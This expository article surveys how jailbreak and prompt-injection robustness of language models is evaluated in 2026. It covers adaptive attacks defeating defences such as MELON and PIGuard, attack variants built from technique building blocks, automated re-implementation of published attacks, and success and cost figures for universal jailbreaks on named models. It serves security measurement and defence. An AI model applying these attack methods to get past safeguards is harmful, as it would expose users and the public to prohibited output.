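Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers more information than many real ones would have. Against the detectors, for example, the search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that tests with complete access are too demanding. They noted that makers of closed models do not reveal the weights of their filters, and that anyone who has the weights of an open model can fine-tune away its safety training without a jailbreak. They gave Apple's Face ID as an example of a system that gets much of its security from keeping its model secret.

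Nasr and colleagues argue that a security test should show whether a defence works, not how inconvenient it is to break, and that a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day does not provide real security. Their results suggest that keeping a defence secret helps only a little in some cases. On a Llama model protected by MELON, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95 per cent when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

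The attacks also took a practical number of queries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini, the median rose from 58 without a defence to 110 with MELON. These medians understate the total effort because they leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded, but most attackers could make a hundred queries.

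A defence that attackers can beat can still be useful if it forces them to make more attempts. In one scenario in the human competition, 11.1 per cent of submissions succeeded against a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.4 per cent when MELON protected it. An attacker would therefore need about 250 attempts per success with MELON, up from about 9 without it. A provider is far more likely to notice 250 attempts, and an attacker who has to get one email past an agent may never get that many. But the comparison isn't clean, because people chose which challenges to work on and how hard to try. In another scenario, submissions to Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with Spotlighting than without it.

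How useful a perplexity filter is depends on the attacker and the harm. It stops someone who copies a published suffix but cannot run a new search. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks and are useful as one part of a larger system. However, the filter gives little protection against a skilled attacker who needs to succeed only once.

Developers can also combine defences. Two filters that each miss 10 per cent of attacks will together miss 1 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but still 10 per cent if they miss the same attacks. An adaptive attacker makes shared misses more likely by looking for inputs that pass both filters. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks continued to work against several detectors at once, so adding more filters of the same kind may help less than one would expect from their separate scores.

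### Adaptive tests in 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested seven of the same 12 defences, comparing the most successful fixed attack on each with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the adaptive average was 11.5 points higher. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had been among the strongest defences against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50 per cent of the time.

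These rates are well below those of Nasr and colleagues, although the direction is the same. The models and attacks differ, so the lower rates don't show that the defences have improved. The study also proposes its own defence, which gives its researchers a reason to highlight weaknesses in the others. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, also finds that different types of defence remain somewhat vulnerable to adaptive attacks, and notes that the results depend on the attacker's budget.

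*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests combinations of defences against an attacker who knows which ones are in use. Some of these defences had originally been tested only against gibberish suffixes, so the study uses a search for fluent text that also targets whatever each defence measures. The paper describes this as a harder test, not a correction of the original ones, so a defence's original score against GCG can be accurate even if the defence fails the new test.

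*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that its defence stopped 94 per cent of injected instructions in a fixed test and 87 per cent under adaptive attack, a much smaller drop than in the 2025 study. No attack in either test authorised an action. However, the defence's developers designed the attacks, and outsiders might find better ones.

Some newer defences, such as CaMeL and Progent, rely less on the model to recognise an attack. They use controls outside the model to limit what an agent can do, so a successful injection may still be unable to trigger a forbidden action. Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL or similar systems, which plan an agent's actions before it reads untrusted text, because this design guarantees that the attack would fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The design also makes these systems suitable for fewer tasks.

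*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that these external defences have not yet had the systematic, independent adaptive testing that defences inside the model have had. Progent's developers attacked part of their own system, and other researchers tried both systems on harder tasks, but nobody has applied the same set of adaptive attacks to all of them. The paper has no evidence that they would fail in the same way.

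## How can a fixed attack set be kept informative?

Once every new model passes a fixed attack set, the set no longer helps testers tell models apart. Models may pass because they were patched, because they were trained on the published strings or because the attacks don't transfer to them. Testers often respond by retiring the set. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard based on 1,000 human-written prompts, has been labeled "deprecated" since January 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, drops two earlier prompt-injection tests because recent models scored close to the maximum on them.

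Retiring a test also ends the comparison with older models. Testers who want to keep one going have several options, each with a cost.

| Remedy | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Hold some prompts back | Prompts that developers are unlikely to have trained on | Outside checks of those prompts |
| Replace prompts on a schedule | Relevance to current attacks | Direct comparison with earlier scores |
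| Build new variants from known techniques | Low cost, and wording that nobody has blocked yet | Coverage of new techniques and of attacks that search |
| Re-run attack methods on each target | Attacks fitted to the model under test | Low cost, and identical prompts for every model |
| Follow a static test with an adaptive one | A comparable score and a harder check | A procedure that anyone can repeat exactly |

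### Private prompts and scheduled renewal

FORTRESS, a newer Scale AI benchmark, has over 1,010 expert-written prompts about weapons, political violence and crime. According to Scale AI's *Fortress*, 500 of them are public, and the leaderboard also uses private prompts to prevent contamination.

Testers can look for contamination if the owner of the attack set publishes one part and withholds another. If the owner splits the prompts at random, the two parts should be equally hard. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5 per cent of 500 public prompts and 10 per cent of 500 private ones. That gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer may have trained on the public part.

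Private prompts become less secret with use, however, because testing a commercial model means sending them to its provider, which may keep copies. Secrecy also does not improve poor transfer, because an unpublished suffix optimised on Vicuna is no better suited to a 2026 model than a published one.

Newer attacks address that problem more directly. OpenAI tested Astra with 1,810 prompt-injection attacks from arenas that the security company Gray Swan held in early 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5 per cent against Astra and 27.0 per cent against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own test of planted instructions, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks, which leaves little room to measure progress in later models. The two results are on different scales, since the first counts success within 15 attempts and the second counts single attacks. OpenAI's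 own test also uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that the company trains its models against.

Renewing an attack set makes scores harder to compare over time. The security vendor F5 publishes a monthly ranking, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, in which higher scores mean better security. Between editions, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B fell from 92.37 to 77.58, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano fell from 91.49 to 74.73. The Qwen model has public weights, which a provider can't quietly change, so its drop is more likely due to a harder test or a different hosting set-up than to a weaker model.

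Running an old model on the new prompts avoids this confusion. Suppose an old model scored 90 on the old set, and on the new set it scores 75 while a newer model scores 85. The newer model is 10 points better on the same prompts, even though the published scores of 90 and 85 suggest a decline. OpenAI reports Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol side by side for this reason, and warns against comparing its results with those in earlier system cards. The method stops working when a provider withdraws the old model.

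### New variants from known techniques

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected jailbreak techniques instead of strings and wrote new prompts around them. They expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to do poorly because providers patch the ones that circulate widely.

Their collection has 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 add something to it, 17 change its form and 6 are follow-up messages. The 21 additions alone allow 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, combinations for each core strategy. With the other blocks included and invalid combinations removed, over 10⁸ variants remain.

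Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 variants at random, spread evenly over the core strategies, and had one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) specify 500 more. All 1,500 are static, meaning that even the follow-up messages stay the same whatever the model replies. They left out GCG and other methods that search against a live target, because searching for so many variants and requests would have taken too many resources.

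This design makes the attack set easy to renew. If developers train a model on the first 1,000 variants, a tester can draw another 1,000 from the same blocks. The model should do worse on the second set if it learned only the exact prompts, but not if it learned to resist the techniques.

The test used 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Timm and colleagues call a variant universal for a model if it works on 75 per cent of the requests in at least one domain, or 54 of 72. Their report gives the threshold as "greater than 75%" in one place and "at least 75%" in another, so a variant with exactly 54 successes in its best domain would count only under the second. The high threshold limits the effect of a few badly chosen requests and picks out jailbreaks that an attacker could reuse. However, success on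 half of the explosives requests does not count towards universality.

Trying every variant on every request with four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts. Timm and colleagues instead first tried each variant on 8 requests per domain and kept it for a domain if it worked on at least 4. They tested the remaining variants on 24 different requests, again with a 50 per cent threshold, and then on all 72 in the domain. The first stage took 240,000 attempts and should lose few good variants, since one that works 75 per cent of the time has about a 97 per cent chance of passing.

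| Model | Universal among 1,000 random variants | Universal among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's variants were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. But the success rates of random and expert variants had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains. A random draw can therefore show which domains each model is weak in, but it greatly understates how easily an experienced attacker would succeed.

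The counts don't measure the number of separate weaknesses. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds the two columns for Grok and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks, but many of them must share building blocks.

Another ranking gives the order some support. F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) reports that Fable 5 entered the company's August list at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

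### What zero successes mean

If none of 1,000 random variants succeeds, the calculation applied to garak's 26 passes gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on the share of variants that are universal jailbreaks. If the draws represent the whole space evenly, a space of 10⁸ variants could still contain about 300,000 of them. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that working variants are rare, but they don't show that none exist.

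They also cover only static attacks. GPT-5.5 scored zero in the same tests, yet the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak of its cyber safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts got prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between the two tests, so the comparison doesn't prove that FAR.AI's variants missed a weakness that was still there.

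The 75 per cent threshold was hard to reach partly because the judge missed many successful attacks. Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 replies and found that it missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the other replies. If those rates held for every variant, a variant would have to work on about 98 per cent of requests to score 75 per cent on average.

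In biology the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so a variant that always worked would score only about 67 per cent. These misses may partly explain why random search found no universal biological jailbreak on any of the four models. The judge can't have missed a third of the jailbreaks for every variant, because ten of the expert's variants passed the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The biology miss rate is also uncertain, since it comes from only 60 jailbroken replies.

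The human check can't show how often the judge misses jailbreaks on the most resistant models, because none of the 200 replies it included from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a real jailbreak. Their absence also suggests that the judge did not overlook many.

FAR.AI expresses the zeros as a cost of more than $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. That figure comes from modelling an attacker who screens variants one at a time until one passes a longer test, whereas the $58 for Grok is the money spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Under the attacker model, a jailbreak of Grok costs between $102 and $206 in the four domains where random search found any. The gap is then 69-fold to 139-fold, depending on the domain, rather than the 245-fold given by dividing $14,200 by $58. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, gives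 a cost of $24 for Grok's cyber domain, which appears to be testing spend divided by jailbreaks found, since the attacker model gives $206.

The bound for biology on Grok and Gemini is also the same as the bound for every domain on the two strongest models. It mostly reflects the limit of what the test could measure, and it applies to attackers who pick variants at random with FAR.AI's tools, whereas an expert might need far less.

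FAR.AI uses the same techniques in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of these attacks can reliably get it to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails lacks protection that other developers already use. A model can pass and still be vulnerable to other attacks.

The first edition can't distinguish between the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both scored zero, so the test could not have shown any improvement between them. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that static attacks tend to level off against the most robust models. FAR.AI promises regular updates and kept some attacks out of the first edition. It also gave the developers a full version of the report before publication, so a later test with the same blocks will partly measure whether the developers fixed what FAR.AI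 had shown them.

### Re-running published attacks

Recombining known techniques does not bring in new ones. Researchers keep publishing attacks after a benchmark's release, but the benchmark can't measure them until someone turns each paper into working code. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, calls this the coverage gap.

Their system automates that work. A planner turns the paper into a specification, a coder writes a module for it, and an auditor checks the code against the specification. The system then runs the attack under the paper's original conditions and compares the success rates:

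deviation = (reproduced ASR) − (ASR in the paper)

Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks this way, 8 of them without any original code. Each took 28.2 minutes on average, or about 14 hours for all 30. The mean deviation was +0.26 percentage points, but positive and negative deviations cancel out, so two attacks that were off by +20 and −20 points would have a mean deviation of zero. The researchers also audited four modules by hand, and these scored between 12 and 16 out of 16 for faithfulness to the original.

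They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and judge. On GPT-5.1, success rates ranged from 0 to 94 per cent and averaged 29.5 per cent. One group of attacks, which share a way of presenting the request, averaged 65.2 per cent on GPT-5.1 and 2.1 per cent on gpt-oss-120b. A benchmark of only those attacks would make GPT-5.1 look weak and gpt-oss-120b nearly immune.

No single kind of search worked best on every target. Attacks that use the target's replies averaged 71.5 per cent on GPT-4, compared with 45.0 per cent for attacks that try many independent versions. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with 26.8 per cent for the first kind and 50.9 per cent for the second.

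Attack methods, like stored strings, can become less effective against newer models. TAP, which revises its prompts after each reply, never succeeded on GPT-5.1. Fang and colleagues used the original papers' settings where they could, so a newer attacker model or a larger budget might have improved the result. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a tree-of-attacks search broke Claude Opus 4.8 on 11.5 per cent of 7,826 requests, while attacks that disguised the request in a fixed way almost never worked. This is compatible with Opus 4.8's zero in the FAR.AI tests, because a search can find a different prompt for each request without finding a single prompt that works on 75 per cent of the requests in a domain.

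*Jailbreak Foundry* is less dynamic than its description suggests. Of its 30 attacks, 16 build the prompt in a single pass, and only 6 use feedback from the target. A developer could train a model against the single-pass attacks much as they could against saved strings. The system does not yet support attacks that need gradients, so it can't re-run GCG. Its requests come from AdvBench, which dates from 2023. Keeping the requests fixed makes the attacks comparable, but models may have learned to refuse those particular requests.

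### A standard test with adaptive checks

Researchers have combined fixed and adaptive tests of image classifiers for years. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranked classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of images a classifier still labels correctly under the worst allowed change. Nobody can calculate this share exactly for a large network. An attack gives only an upper bound, which falls whenever a stronger attack succeeds on more images.

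The leaderboard tests every classifier with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to make the classifier mislabel, and an image counts as safe only if all four fail. Outsiders can also submit results from adaptive attacks. The leaderboard shows the AutoAttack score so that classifiers can be compared fairly. A separate column shows the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, which is the best current estimate of each classifier's robustness.

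AutoAttack also warns testers when its result may be unreliable. Its first three attacks use gradients. The fourth does not, so it has less information, and if it still lowers robust accuracy by more than a further 0.2 points, the defence is probably interfering with the gradients. The warning was prompted by one such case, a classifier whose developers had reported robust accuracy of 52.4 per cent. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50 per cent, and adapting the test to restart the fourth attack 30 times instead of once reduced it to 7.40 per cent.

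Testers could use a similar warning sign for suffixes. If strings transferred from another model work better than a GCG search on the target itself, the search is probably failing, and the target's resistance to it is little evidence that the target is robust.

Other parts of *RobustBench* are harder to copy. Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that give useful gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying, because standard attacks are unreliable against other classifiers. Those rules would exclude SmoothLLM, which changes prompts at random, and most commercial systems, whose filters outsiders can't inspect. Jailbreaks also have no equivalent of the precise limit on how much an image attacker may change each pixel, so no set of four attacks could cover them as thoroughly.

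A static test is also a poor way to decide which models need adaptive testing. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco, which sells security products, compared 15 closed models using about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks that adjusted to the models' replies.

The attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18 per cent with single prompts to 73 per cent over several turns. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest multi-turn rate, about 8 per cent. For more than half the models, the two rates differed by at least 15 percentage points. The two tests differ in length as well as in adaptation, so the gap doesn't measure adaptation alone. But a tester who gave adaptive tests only to models that failed the single prompts would have skipped some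 of the models where those tests reveal the most. A failed static test can justify stopping a release early, but a model that passes should still get the adaptive test.

### What developers and institutes do in 2026

OpenAI tested its Astra model on a fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cyberattacks, which attacker models had written to break earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, to test whether resistance carries over to a new attacker as well as to new prompts.

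*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap could come from how OpenAI made the prompts, which target earlier models and so put those models at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the 100 prompts that broke the older model, the older model will refuse none of them and the newer one will refuse about 90 per cent. OpenAI notes that lower scores for older models are expected for this reason, but it still treats Astra's high refusal rates as a sign that the model's robustness training worked.

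The 59 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect result on FAR.AI's leaderboard come from different kinds of test. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model alone, while FAR.AI used the public API, where filters and other safeguards may also block attacks. FAR.AI also counted only prompts that worked on most requests in a domain. Developers need tests of the model alone to find out which layer is weak, and customers need tests through the API to know how the whole product behaves.

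OpenAI's second test for Astra uses attackers that read the model's replies and change strategy over several turns. The model succeeds only if it withstands all n attacks, which OpenAI considers especially hard when n is large. OpenAI also re-tests jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and runs new automated attacks alongside them.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card also has separate sections on single-turn requests, multi-turn tests, outside red-teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, the company reported success rates over campaigns of 200 attempts in which the attacker learned from its results, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*.

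The UK AISI relies on experts who look for new universal jailbreaks and work with developers to fix them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies reported that his team had broken every system it tested. A success rate of 100 per cent can't distinguish one system from another, so the institute also records how long a jailbreak takes to find. For some models, that time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.
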